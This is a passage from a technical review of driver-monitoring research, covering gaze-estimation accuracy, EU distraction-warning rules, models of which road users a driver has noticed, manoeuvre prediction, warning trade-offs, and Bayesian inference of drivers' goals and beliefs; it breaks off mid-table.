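A forecast is also weaker evidence than a measurement, even when the two have the same average error. The model learns where drivers usually look after certain head movements. If a driver turns to speak to a child in the back seat, the model may predict an ordinary shoulder check. A system that treated this prediction as a real look would record a check that never happened. Cameras at several angles are a more direct solution, because one may still capture the eyes when another can't. Sharma and Chakraborty report that these setups handle large head movements better.

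Accuracy also varies with the driver's posture and seat position, and it can fall sharply in conditions unlike those in the model's training data. On one public collection of face pictures, Cao and colleagues' gaze model had an error of 4.1 degrees when trained on other people in the same collection, and 6.9 degrees when trained on a different collection. For the worst pairing of collections, the error reached 24.2 degrees. Cameras, lighting and people all differed between collections, so these results can't show how much each contributed. They do suggest that testing on new people isn't enough if the camera and surroundings stay the same.

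The people in these studies were also less varied than the driving public. All 35 Kanpur drivers were men aged 25 to 51 who drove for a living. Only three of them were in the test group, so the 59.5% result gives little evidence of how accuracy varies between drivers.

### The EU distraction-warning rule

Since 7 July 2026, EU law has required all new cars to have an advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) system, which warns drivers who look away from the road for too long. New vehicle types have had to meet the requirement since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) sets out the technical rules, and a UN regulation based on it followed in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

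The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the system to warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds of looking down into a defined zone at 50 km/h or above, and after at most 6 seconds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds for declared conditions that make monitoring harder. The zone lies more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and includes the lap, the knees, and any controls and screens that low. By default, it excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side.

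At 50 km/h, a car travels 49 metres within the 3.5-second limit. At 49 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds and the car travels 82 metres. ETSC's *Letter on Concerns ADDW System Requirements* (2023) criticised the 6-second limit in the draft because speeds below 50 km/h are typical of towns, where drivers often meet pedestrians and cyclists. It cited evidence linking glances of more than 2 seconds away from the windscreen to a doubled risk of collision. ETSC also objected that the rules required no warning when a driver turns towards the back of the car, although some suppliers had said this was fairly easy to detect.

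Current technology can meet this rule much more easily than it can match gaze to objects. A driver must look down at least 30 degrees to enter the zone, so an error of 6 degrees will rarely make someone looking straight ahead appear to be looking at their lap. A car can comply without identifying which road users the driver has looked at.

The approval test covers up to 14 places inside the car, including the driver's lap, the gear lever and the central screen. A test driver stares at each place once at a lower speed and once at a higher one, and the testers check whether the warning comes in time, allowing an extra half-second for measurement uncertainty. If the system misses a look, they can repeat the test, and the system fails only if it also misses two repeats. One test driver is enough, and unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise, that person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has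 no facial hair except eyebrows. The manufacturer must separately provide evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, within its declared limits.

Drivers may switch off the warnings or the whole system, depending on what the manufacturer allows, but the system returns to normal when they next start the car. It may also switch off automatically while the car is assisting with both steering and speed (Level 2 driving), if that assistance has suitable driver monitoring of its own, so the timing limits for distraction warnings need not apply then.

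The rule tests where the driver's eyes point, so it does not require a warning when a driver looks at the road without taking it in. The Commission set the requirements at a level it thought existing systems could reach. It plans to adopt further rules by July 2027, covering repeated short glances, mental distraction and looking towards the rear.

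## Estimating which objects the driver is aware of

Drivers can miss an object they look at, or notice one they haven't looked at, so software needs more than gaze data to estimate what they are aware of. To train and test this software, researchers need a record of what drivers noticed, and each method of collecting that record distorts it in a different way.

### Measuring what a driver has noticed

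Researchers usually study object-level awareness as part of situation awareness, which also includes understanding what nearby objects are doing and predicting what they will do next. The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes a driving simulator, hides the road users and asks the driver where they were. The questions come too late to affect where the driver looked before the freeze, but the answers depend on memory. A driver who noticed a van and then forgot it gives the same answer as one who never saw it. *Measuring Driver Perception* (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020) therefore argues that SAGAT measures recollection instead of awareness. The freeze also interrupts the driving and can't show when the driver first noticed the van.

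*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, covers 38 tools. SAGAT still has the most extensive evidence of validity among them, although there are concerns about how practical it is.

Other methods question drivers while they drive. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), experimenters ask questions aloud and record how quickly the driver answers, as a sign of how readily the information came to mind. Daze displays questions on a screen. After the car passes an accident, for example, the screen may show a question about whether the driver noticed any emergency vehicles. These methods rely less on memory, but answering distracts drivers from the road, and Daze also makes them look at the screen. A question about something still in view may prompt the driver to look for it. Experimenters can ask only a few questions per drive, so they learn nothing about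 most of the objects the driver passes.

In *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* (2024), Biswas, Gupta and colleagues had people press a button on the steering wheel whenever they noticed a new road user. One set of four buttons was for vehicles and another was for pedestrians and two-wheelers, and each button in a set stood for a direction. The software labelled a road user "unaware" until the driver pressed the matching button and "aware" afterwards. This gives a label for almost every road user and the approximate time the driver noticed it.

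The researchers think pressing buttons does not disturb natural gaze, but drivers who have to report every road user probably search for them more thoroughly than usual. They may also press late, or forget to press, when they are busy with a turn. The labels do not show when a driver forgets a road user, because a road user labeled "aware" keeps that label for as long as it remains in view. *Appendices for Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* reports that when a press could have referred to several road users, the researchers checked where the driver had been looking. Some labels therefore depend partly on gaze, which could make gaze seem a better guide to awareness than it is.

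### Adding peripheral vision and memory

In *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021) built a model to predict drivers' SAGAT answers. Their data came from 44 people who watched driving videos while moving a steering wheel and pedals to match. The videos paused at eight junctions, and the questions covered 28 road users in all, giving 1,232 answers.

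For each road user, the model used how close the driver's gaze had come to it in the 10 seconds before the pause, and how long the gaze had stayed within 2.5, 4.1, 9.1 and 15 degrees of it, to allow for peripheral vision. The model also used properties such as the road user's movement, its contrast with the background and whether its path crossed the car's.

A final step allowed for limited short-term memory. The model ranked everything in the scene from most to least likely to be noticed, then gave each object a memory score:

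*M = tanh(R − N)*

Here *R* is the object's rank and *N* is the assumed memory capacity. The model worked best with *N* set to 7. At that setting, the top five objects get almost the same score, between −1.00 and −0.96, and the score rises steeply from the sixth to the eighth. Since the scenes contained 7.5 objects on average, this step mainly affected the least noticeable objects in crowded scenes.

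| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None: always answer "not aware" | 55.8% |
| Whether gaze stayed within 2.5 degrees for over 120 milliseconds | 54.9% |
| Gaze distance and object position | 62.0% |
| Gaze distance, object position and peripheral vision | 62.3% |
| Gaze distance, object position and object properties | 69.9% |
| All of the above | 71.5% |
| All of the above and memory | 72.4% |

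Most of the improvement came from the object properties, which added 7.9 percentage points. Peripheral vision then added 1.6 points and memory 0.9. People were evidently more likely to report some kinds of road user than others, regardless of where they had looked. In the study, people labelled the object properties by hand, but a production car would have to measure them itself.

One property recorded whether a road user had crossed the edge of a numbered answer area in the last second before the pause, which could lead a driver to choose the wrong number. The model was therefore learning to predict answering mistakes as well as gaps in awareness. The tests used junctions outside the training data but the same 44 people, so they don't show how well the model would work for a new driver.

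### Estimating awareness from noisy gaze

In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) asked observers to judge what people had noticed, instead of asking the people themselves. Twenty-three people watched driving videos with their heads in a chin rest while an accurate eye tracker recorded their gaze. Observers then watched clips of about 10 seconds with the gaze marked on the picture, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the viewer was aware of a chosen spot.

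The model takes four seconds of video and a noisy estimate of gaze, and produces a map of how aware the person is of each part of the scene. Training encourages high awareness wherever the person is looking. It also encourages awareness to move with the object and fade gradually, and total awareness to stay roughly constant because attention is limited.

The observers' ratings are guesses based mainly on gaze. If a viewer looked at a motorcycle without noticing it, an observer would probably give a high rating, and the model would learn to make the same mistake.

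With ratings rescaled to 0–1, the model's mean squared error was about 0.14. A simpler method, which spread each past gaze point over a small area and moved it with the scene, had an error of 0.36 to 0.46. That method is a weak baseline, because always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. If the ratings were spread evenly over the five steps, that constant answer would have an error of 0.125, slightly lower than the model's.

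The model's error hardly changed when the researchers made the gaze noise 15 times larger. This tolerance to noise would help in a car with a poor gaze tracker. It may also mean that the model relies heavily on where people usually look, in which case it could miss the unusual driver who has overlooked something obvious.

### A model trained on button presses

Biswas, Gupta and colleagues used their button presses to train a model that judges every road user in view at once. The data came from 20 people, who completed 80 drives in a virtual-reality simulator, totalling more than 320 minutes. Many routes took them past hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a turning vehicle. The model works as follows:

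1. The simulator supplies a picture of the view ahead in which it has marked the vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers and left out everything else.
2. Software takes the last 10 seconds of gaze data and removes saccades, when drivers see little.
3. It follows each remaining gaze direction to the first point it meets outside the car, then calculates where that point appears in the current picture. This corrects for the car's own movement.
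4. It draws these points as dots, with the most recent ones brightest.
5. A neural network compares the two pictures and labels each pixel "aware", "unaware" or "background".
6. Each road user receives whichever of the labels "aware" and "unaware" covers more of its pixels.

During training, the researchers ignored the network's errors on any road user that the driver had noticed more than 10 seconds earlier. The gaze history would no longer include the look that made the driver aware, so the network would have learned from incomplete information.

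They tested the network on 16 drives by people who were not in the training data. It was right about 72.3% of road users:

| Method | Accuracy | "Unaware" answers that were correct | Unnoticed road users found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "unaware" | 53.0% | 53% | 100% |
| Answer "aware" if gaze touched the road user in the last 10 seconds | 46.9% | 41% | 54% |
| Handcrafted features, based on Zhu and colleagues | 65.5% | 66% | 69% |
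| Neural network | 72.3% | 73% | 77% |

The comparison with handcrafted features is weaker evidence for the network than it appears, because Biswas and colleagues had to rebuild the earlier model without its code. They left out the memory step and most of the object properties, which had contributed most of the gain in the original study. The rebuilt model also needed so much computer memory that they could train it on only about 15% of their training data. The original model's 72.4% came from different people, scenes and labels, so it doesn't show which method is better either.

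### Why the simple gaze rule fails

Checking whether the driver looked at something was less accurate than ignoring gaze altogether. Part of the reason is that always answering "unaware" is correct for 53% of road users. Always answering "aware" would be correct for the other 47%, which is almost exactly the gaze rule's score.

The rule misses road users that the driver noticed through peripheral vision, and it can count one as known when the driver's gaze merely swept across it. Timing may also cause errors. A driver needs a moment to recognise a pedestrian and press the button, and during that moment the rule outputs "aware" while the label is still "unaware". The driver may also still know about a car they last looked at 15 seconds ago, which is outside the rule's 10-second limit.

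The published figures don't show which kind of mistake was more common, because they are inconsistent. With 53% of road users unnoticed, the 41% and 54% in the table would imply an accuracy of about 34%, not the published 46.9%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different set of road users.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar result with their rule, which scored 54.9% against 55.8% for guessing. But when they varied how close the gaze had to come to a road user, the area under the curve was 0.713. Given one road user the driver reported and one they didn't, the gaze measure therefore ranks the reported one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaze contains useful information, but a fixed cut-off between "looked" and "didn't look" discards much of it.

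### Which parts of the model matter

Biswas, Gupta and colleagues also tested versions of their network with one part changed. The complete network scored 72.2% in this comparison.

| Change | Accuracy | Unnoticed road users found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 77% |
| No fading of older gaze points | 69.7% | 66% |
| 20 seconds of gaze history | 69.3% | 57% |
| Training errors on long-known road users included | 69.0% | 58% |
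| Saccades left in | 66.7% | 57% |
| 5 seconds of gaze history | 64.8% | 68% |
| Ordinary colour picture instead of marked road users | 54.3% | 29% |

Shortening the history to 5 seconds lowered performance by 7.4 percentage points, which suggests that looks from 5 to 10 seconds ago still help predict what a driver knows. Leaving in the saccades lowered it by 5.5 points. Fading the older dots made less difference, so where the driver looked seems to matter more than the exact order of the looks.

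Performance fell most when the network was given an ordinary colour picture. It then had to find the road users as well as judge awareness, and it did barely better than guessing. In the main test, the simulator marked every road user perfectly. Separate detection software could do this in a real car, but its errors and the gaze tracker's would add to those of the awareness model.

The simulated camera also covered only 90 degrees in front of the car, so the model can't judge whether a driver knows about a vehicle in the blind spot. *DriverGaze360*, a 2026 dataset of about a million images from 19 drivers, covers the full circle around the car, but it records what drivers looked at, not what they noticed.

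### Missed warnings and nuisance alerts

An assistance system can use an awareness estimate to warn drivers only about things they have missed. Errors in the estimate cause missed warnings or nuisance alerts about things drivers already know about. According to figures from Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, the driver would be unaware of 53 road users in a typical set of 100. The network would find about 41 of these and miss 12, and it would also flag about 15 of the 47 that the driver already knew about.

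Accuracy treats these mistakes as equally bad, but a designer need not. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the driver is unaware of a hazard, *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of failing to give a needed warning and *C*<sub>nuisance</sub> is the cost of a needless one. Warning has the lower expected cost when:

*p > C*<sub>nuisance</sub> */ (C*<sub>nuisance</sub> *+ C*<sub>miss</sub>*)*

If a missed warning is nine times as bad as a nuisance alert, the system should warn whenever *p* is above 10%. It would then give many needless warnings, and drivers may start to ignore alerts or turn them off, and so miss a warning they need.

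Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024) examined this trade-off in *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, using forward collision warnings, which alert a driver who is getting too close to the vehicle ahead. They selected 60 episodes from a set of real-road alerts. Observers had judged 92% of the alerts in that set to be nuisances or unlikely to precede a crash. For the study, observers watched videos of the 60 episodes, marked when the driver was paying attention to the vehicle ahead, and judged whether a warning was needed.

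The researchers assumed that a driver who looks away expects the vehicle ahead to continue at the speed they last saw. Their system starts with an ordinary warning distance and adds:

*1.8 × (last speed seen − current speed)*

If the vehicle ahead slows from 25 to 20 metres per second while the driver is looking at a phone, the warning distance grows by 9 metres. If the vehicle speeds up instead, the distance shrinks and the warning comes later.

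The published rates correspond to 15 episodes in which most observers wanted a warning and 31 in which they did not:

| Method | Needed warnings given | Needless warnings given |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary collision warning | 6 of 15 | 5 of 31 |
| Warning based only on looking away | 9 of 15 | 12 of 31 |
| Warning only if the driver looks away and the distance is risky | 1 of 15 | 0 of 31 |
| Warning distance adjusted for what the driver last saw | 11 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

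Biswas and colleagues describe their method as reducing false alarms. It gave fewer than a warning based only on looking away, but more than the ordinary system. Its clearest benefit was giving five more of the needed warnings than the ordinary system did. Requiring both inattention and a risky distance before warning the driver eliminated the false alarms but also suppressed 14 of the 15 needed warnings, so using awareness to suppress alerts can be dangerous.

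In some episodes, observers wanted a warning even though the driver was watching the vehicle ahead, because the driver wasn't reacting. An awareness estimate alone can't identify these cases. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found that better situation awareness was only moderately associated with better task performance. One cautious design would warn earlier when estimated awareness is low but would not cancel an urgent warning when it is high.

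### Tests on real roads

Stapel and colleagues tested the link between gaze and awareness in traffic. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at junctions in Delft, in a car that tracked both their eyes and nearby road users. After each turn, they parked and picked out the road users they had encountered from pictures that also showed road users from earlier drives. Testing them after the turn avoided distracting them at the junction, but they had to remember for about a minute what they had seen.

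Drivers had looked within 2 degrees of 72.8% of the road users that mattered to the turn, but later recognised only 36.1%. They probably noticed more than they later recognised, since someone can give way to a cyclist without remembering what the cyclist looked like. Drivers also recognised 18% of the road users they had never looked within 10 degrees of, though some of these may have been lucky guesses. Gaze helped predict which road users mattered to the turn, but not which ones the driver would recognise.

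This result is a reason not to rely on gaze alone, but it doesn't show that awareness can't be estimated on real roads. All the drivers were men from one university department, and their recognition scores were an imperfect measure of what they had noticed at the time.

A useful alert must also concern something that matters. In *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving*, Biswas (2024) combined the button-press model with an estimate of each road user's importance, based on whether a change in its behaviour would alter the car's planned path. In recordings of simulated drives, the combined system identified important road users that the driver had missed. Nobody heard the alerts while driving, so the study didn't test whether they would help or change where drivers looked. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes using visual and sound cues to direct a driver's gaze to a hazard during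 an unexpected takeover, but presents only a conceptual framework.

A more recent system, *TriDrive* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has given live warnings on real roads, although it doesn't estimate awareness of individual objects. It combines measurements of the driver's face, head and hands with the car's speed and the road ahead. Fourteen people drove the same route in their own cars with TriDrive and with the driver monitor from openpilot, an existing driver-assistance system, without knowing which was which. On seven-point scales, they rated TriDrive's warnings 1.79 points more appropriate and 2.67 points more timely than openpilot's, but also 1.17 points more annoying. Seven preferred TriDrive, four preferred openpilot and three had no preference.

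TriDrive's higher ratings may partly reflect its more frequent warnings, because the researchers didn't fully compare how many warnings each driver received. They also gave participants no distracting tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether the system would help a driver who had missed something important.

A system can also wait briefly when the evidence is unclear. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a model to choose between staying silent, observing for longer and alerting the driver. On 221 held-out dashcam clips, its F1 score, which reflects both missed and needless alerts, rose from 0.585 to 0.686. The model doesn't monitor the driver, but the same choice could be useful in a system that does. If a driver might be about to glance at a cyclist, waiting half a second could avoid a nuisance alert, as long as there is still enough time to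 brake.

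## Predicting the driver's next manoeuvre

An assistance system would need to predict the driver's next manoeuvre even if it had exact information about what the driver had noticed. Researchers usually treat this as a separate task. A model takes several seconds of data on the driver's gaze and head movements, the steering, the speed and the surroundings, and predicts whether the driver will change lane, turn, stop or carry on. A correct prediction before the manoeuvre begins gives the assistance system time to warn the driver or prepare to brake.

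### How researchers score predictions

Lead time is how long before a manoeuvre the model predicts it correctly. At 30 metres per second, a lead time of 3 seconds gives the system 90 metres of road. Lead times from different studies are hard to compare because researchers disagree about when a manoeuvre starts. *Dynamics of Driver's Gaze* (Martin, Vora and colleagues, 2018) counts back from the moment a tyre was about to cross the lane marking, when the driver would normally have been steering for a while. *Gaze-based Intention Anticipation over Driving Manoeuvres in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Louw and colleagues, 2020) counts back from the driver's first action, and includes only the time during which the model held the correct prediction without changing it.

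Recall is the share of real manoeuvres that the model predicts. Precision is the share of its predictions that come true. A false alarm is a prediction of a manoeuvre that doesn't happen.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is misleading when manoeuvres are rare. Martin and colleagues recorded 82 lane changes in 273 minutes of driving. If those were all the lane changes, about 2.5% of five-second windows would lead to one, or 25 in every 1,000. Suppose a model predicts 20 of those 25 and gives false alarms in 5% of the other 975 windows:

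| Measure | The model | Always answering "no lane change" |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes predicted | 20 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| False alarms | 49 | 0 |
| Recall | 80% | 0% |
| Precision | 29% | None, as it makes no predictions |
| Accuracy | 94.6% | 97.5% |

The useless method has the higher accuracy. Precision also depends on the mix of test examples. Martin and colleagues compared 82 lane changes with 333 segments of lane keeping, so lane changes made up a fifth of their examples. The imaginary model would have a precision of about 80% on that mix, but only about 30% in ordinary driving.

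### From mirror glances to video models

Early systems predicted manoeuvres from the car's own movement. *Mind2Drive* (2026) points out that this ties prediction to the start of the movement and misses the earlier stage, when the driver has formed an intention but not acted on it. *Looking Inside Out* (2023) cites a finding that the car's movement correlates significantly with the coming manoeuvre only about 0.55 seconds beforehand. To predict earlier, researchers turned to the driver's eyes and head.

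Martin and colleagues predicted lane changes from simple statistics of where seven drivers looked. Their software assigned each moment of gaze to one of eight zones, such as the rear-view mirror, or to "eyes closed", and calculated the share of each five-second window that the driver spent on each zone. They averaged these shares for left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping, and matched each new window to the closest average. One second before the tyre reached the line, this method recognised over 75% of lane changes. Using the longest glance at each zone instead lowered the figure to about 60%, perhaps because some drivers take one long look where others take several short ones. These figures are recall, so they don't show how many false alarms the method would give on an ordinary drive.

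Brain4Cars, a project from the mid-2010s, combined video of the driver with information about the road and the car. According to Wu and colleagues, its first version predicted manoeuvres 3.5 seconds ahead with an F1 score above 80%. A later version reached a precision of 90.5% using a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from each frame to the next. During training, the penalty for mistakes grew exponentially as the manoeuvre approached. *Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this encouraged early predictions. It also argues for tracking gaze as well as head movement, because a driver can check a mirror without turning their head.

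Wu and colleagues tested how well gaze alone predicts a driver's manoeuvre in an emergency. In a simulator, 75 drivers sat in an automated car following another car at 70 mph. The car ahead braked hard, an alert invited the driver to take over, and the driver had about three seconds to brake or swerve. The software compared the driver's gaze with recordings of other drivers, stretching or compressing time so that fast and slow versions of the same pattern lined up. From fixations, it predicted the manoeuvre correctly 90.8% of the time in the first trial and 93.5% in the second, with average lead times of 3.8 and 3.6 seconds. From every raw gaze point, it was right 77% and 86% of the time, respectively.

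The tests behind these percentages were tiny. The researchers trained on 95% of the cases. Under their rounding rule, each test contained at most three drivers and left out any manoeuvre that fewer than 20 drivers had chosen. They repeated the random split 500 times, which reduces the influence of any one split but doesn't add drivers.

Recent work uses much larger recordings of ordinary driving, and some of its results are more modest. *DriveMotion* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 301 drivers to try to predict manoeuvres up to two seconds ahead from eight seconds of the driver's head and body positions. Each manoeuvre's score was its precision, averaged across levels of recall, divided by how common the manoeuvre was, so guessing would score about 1. Left turns scored 2.8 and hard braking 2.9. For a manoeuvre that starts in 1% of windows, a score of 2.9 means an average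 precision of 2.9%. Predictions of lane changes were no better than chance.

The model had no direct measurement of gaze, so it could easily have missed mirror checks that drivers made by moving only their eyes. Drivers' head movement began to rise before manoeuvres. Their arms moved 3.4 times as much as in steady driving, but that figure covers the period from two seconds before the manoeuvre began to two seconds after, so some of the movement was probably drivers turning the wheel.

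TriDrive, the driver monitor that Wang and colleagues tested on real roads, also forecasts events from data on the driver, the car and the road together. For each 0.2-second step, it estimates the probability *h* that an event will begin, given that it hasn't begun already. The probability that the event begins within *K* steps is:

*P = 1 − (1 − h<sub>1</sub>)(1 − h<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − h<sub>K</sub>)*

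A 2% probability in each of the 15 steps that make up three seconds gives a combined probability of 26%. In recordings of 162 drivers with assistance switched on, using driver and road data to refine the forecast of the car's movement improved prediction of the start of rapid steering, raising the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.084. The steering label depends only on how fast the steering angle changes, so it may sometimes record the assistance system's steering instead of the driver's.

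### What gaze adds to a video model

Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, measured how much gaze data improves a video model and tried to make the model output explanations for its predictions. They selected 1,568 clips, each 7 to 15 seconds long, from an existing collection that included eye-tracking data. The clips covered seven manoeuvres: going straight, turning left or right, changing lane to the left or right, slowing or stopping, and making a U-turn.

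Annotators watched each clip and explained the manoeuvre by choosing one or more of 17 statements about the car and road, for example that the car was nearing a junction or that the left lane was clear ahead. They also chose one of 15 descriptions of where the driver was looking. Ten annotators voted on ambiguous cases.

The model receives one video of the road ahead and another of the driver's view. It groups similar features from different frames, scores each of the 17 statements, and predicts the manoeuvre from those scores. An engineer can therefore check whether the model predicted a left turn because of a green light or because a turning was coming up. For one type of network, this design lowered manoeuvre accuracy only from 74.8% to 73.2%. The explanations were much less accurate, at 31% in the best version.

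In the gaze test, the researchers varied what the model received from the driver's view. The circles in the table are crops centred on the driver's gaze point.

| Gaze input | Manoeuvre accuracy | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 68.1% | 8.8% |
| Whole view with the gaze point marked | 71.6% | 14.0% |
| 50-pixel circle | 67.9% | 14.3% |
| 150-pixel circle | 70.2% | 20.6% |
| 250-pixel circle | 72.6% | 23.7% |
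| 350-pixel circle | 74.1% | 26.4% |
| 450-pixel circle | 74.6% | 25.3% |
| 550-pixel circle | 74.3% | 24.6% |

The best crop raised manoeuvre accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. The smallest circle was centred on the same gaze point but did not raise accuracy, so accurate prediction seems to require the scene around that point as well. The three largest circles differed by only one or two clips, which probably means little.

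The network that best predicted manoeuvres may also have relied more on the scene, such as turnings and traffic lights, than on the order of the driver's glances. When Karuppasamy and colleagues shuffled the video frames, it lost much less accuracy than another network.

### Combining gaze with control input

Gaze can provide early evidence of a goal, but often provides none. Aronson and Admoni, in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, studied this with a robot arm. Twelve people used a joystick to make the arm pick up one of two cups. An assistance system inferred which cup they wanted from their joystick input, their natural gaze, or both, and helped move the arm.

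The joystick could control only two directions of movement at a time. People usually began by moving the arm forwards and levelling it, which they had to do for either cup, so these movements did not help the system infer the goal. If the system had known which cup the person wanted, it could already have been moving the arm sideways. A glance at one cup could supply that information. The system multiplied the probabilities from gaze and the joystick for each cup, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. If the left cup has a probability of 90% based on gaze and 50% based on the joystick, the combined probability is 90%. If the joystick probability is only 10%, the two sources cancel out and the result is 50%.

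People took longer with gaze alone than with either of the other methods, and in 35% of trials they never fixated on either cup. Wrong predictions were worse than missing ones. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved towards it. The person then looked at that cup to avoid hitting it, which reinforced the wrong prediction. One participant compared the experience to holding on to a slimy eel.

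When the system used both gaze and joystick input, gaze gave an early prediction in 21 of 47 trials. These trials were shorter and needed less joystick input than trials with the joystick alone. Across all 47 trials, however, adding gaze brought no improvement. Aronson and Admoni did not assign the early glances at random, so people may have glanced early in trials that were going well for other reasons.

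The same split between gaze and movement makes sense in a car. Before a driver starts to steer, the wheel gives little evidence of a coming lane change, and a mirror check may be the best clue. Once the driver turns the wheel, the steering is usually better evidence of the manoeuvre. A look at a car in the next lane is ambiguous for the same reason as a look at a cup. The driver may be planning to pull in behind that car, or may have decided to stay in lane because of it.

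### When a correct prediction is a poor guide

The manoeuvre models described above learn from labels that record what happened, usually the manoeuvre that the driver carried out. Such labels don't record informed intent, or what the driver would want if they knew what the system had detected. Suppose three drivers want to move right, and each has a car in the blind spot:

| What the driver knows | What the driver does | Training label | Informed intent |
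|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't noticed the car | Moves over | Lane change | Wait |
| Has noticed the car and thinks the gap is too small | Stays in lane | Lane keeping | Wait |
| Has noticed the car and thinks the gap is large enough | Moves over | Lane change | Move over |

Predicting a lane change for the driver who hasn't noticed the car counts as correct, even though that driver would have abandoned the manoeuvre on seeing it. The driver who knowingly accepts the gap gets the same label. If a model detects that the driver who waits wants to change lane, its prediction counts as a false alarm because no lane change follows.

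The labels in the emergency study by Wu and colleagues are a poor guide to whether an action served the driver's purpose. Fifteen of the 61 cases in the first trial ended in a crash, but a driver who braked too late has the same label, "brake", as one who stopped safely.

Researchers can label intent separately from action by assigning people a goal. In *Inferring User Intention using Gaze in Vehicles*, Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2018) showed people street videos and asked them to find a particular place, such as a shop, and keep looking at it. The assigned place was the correct label, whatever the person did next. But people told to keep looking at a target may not look around as they would when choosing their own destination. In a similar driving experiment, researchers could tell people to take an exit and then place a car in their blind spot, so that the goal would be known even if they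 had to delay the lane change.

### Do mirror glances already reveal awareness?

A defender of manoeuvre prediction could reply that a model using gaze already accounts for the driver's awareness. Drivers usually check a mirror before changing lane, so the model will give a lane change a lower probability if the driver hasn't checked. A confident prediction of a lane change would therefore suggest that the driver knows what is in the lane.

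The blind-spot case is a counterexample, because the driver checks the mirror but it doesn't show the other car. Suppose 100 drivers look in the mirror, see an empty lane and move over, but ten of them have a car in the blind spot. If their glances look alike, a model that relies on gaze will predict a lane change for all 100. It will predict every manoeuvre correctly but be wrong about the informed intent of the ten drivers who most need help.

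The reply also fails for drivers who don't look at all. In Martin and colleagues' method, a driver who looks straight ahead before changing lane would resemble one who is keeping their lane. The model may therefore miss the lane change of the driver who most needs a warning. A low predicted probability of a lane change can mean either that the driver doesn't want to change lane or is about to do so without checking.

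Martin and colleagues found that their software usually underestimated how long drivers looked anywhere other than the road ahead, because those glances were short. They also questioned an earlier system that detected mirror checks partly from the road and the car's movement. It might learn when a driver should check the mirror instead of whether the driver did. Like a gaze forecast, it could then record checks that never happened.

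The reply would be stronger for a model that also received the positions of nearby vehicles. It could learn that drivers who look at a close vehicle usually wait, while those who haven't looked often change lanes anyway, so it would still predict a lane change for an unaware driver. To estimate informed intent, the system would have to predict what the same driver would do after noticing the car. Models that explicitly include the driver's beliefs can represent this hypothetical case.

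## Inferring what the driver wants and believes together

Steering towards an occupied lane is sensible if the driver wants to be in that lane and believes it is empty. An assistance system can therefore infer goal and belief together by considering each combination of the two, working out how likely the driver's steering would be under it, and giving more weight to the combinations that make the steering likely. *AutoToM* (2025) describes this method, called Bayesian inverse planning, and attributes it to Baker and colleagues (2009). A manoeuvre classifier, by contrast, learns to map the driver's movements directly to a manoeuvre, without representing what the driver believes.

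### From action back to goal and belief

The system needs three sets of probabilities:

- how likely each goal is before the driver acts, for example because an exit is close
- how likely each belief is, given what was visible and where the driver looked, which an observation model supplies
- how likely each action is for a driver with a particular goal and belief.

Bayes' rule combines them:

*P(goal, belief | action, looks) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(belief | looks) × P(goal)*

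The vertical bar means "given", and "looks" stands for what was visible and where the driver looked. The sign ∝ means the system multiplies the three probabilities for every combination, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This version simplifies by assuming that the driver's goal doesn't affect what the driver notices, although drivers who want to change lanes usually check the new lane first.

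Researchers often model the driver's decisions as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The road has a true state, including the position of every vehicle, but the driver sees only part of it, and imperfectly. The driver forms a belief from these observations and chooses the action that would best serve the goal if the belief were right. The action changes the state of the road, the driver makes new observations, and the cycle repeats. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

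The assistance system's problem is also a POMDP. Its radar may detect a car in the blind spot, but the system can't observe the driver's goal or belief directly, so it must estimate both as part of the hidden state.

### The blind-spot case in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A car is in the driver's blind spot, and the system gives a 30% chance that the driver wants to move into that lane. It gives a 70% chance that the driver is unaware of the car, whether or not the driver wants the lane. A driver who wants the lane and is unaware of the car steers right with probability 0.8. A driver who wants the lane but knows about the car steers right with probability 0.05, because most would wait. A driver who doesn't want the lane steers right with probability 0.02, perhaps to avoid a pothole. The driver then steers right.

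| Explanation | Probability before steering | Probability of steering right | Product | Probability after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the lane, unaware of the car | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.1680 | 0.90 |
| Wants the lane, aware of the car | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.02 |
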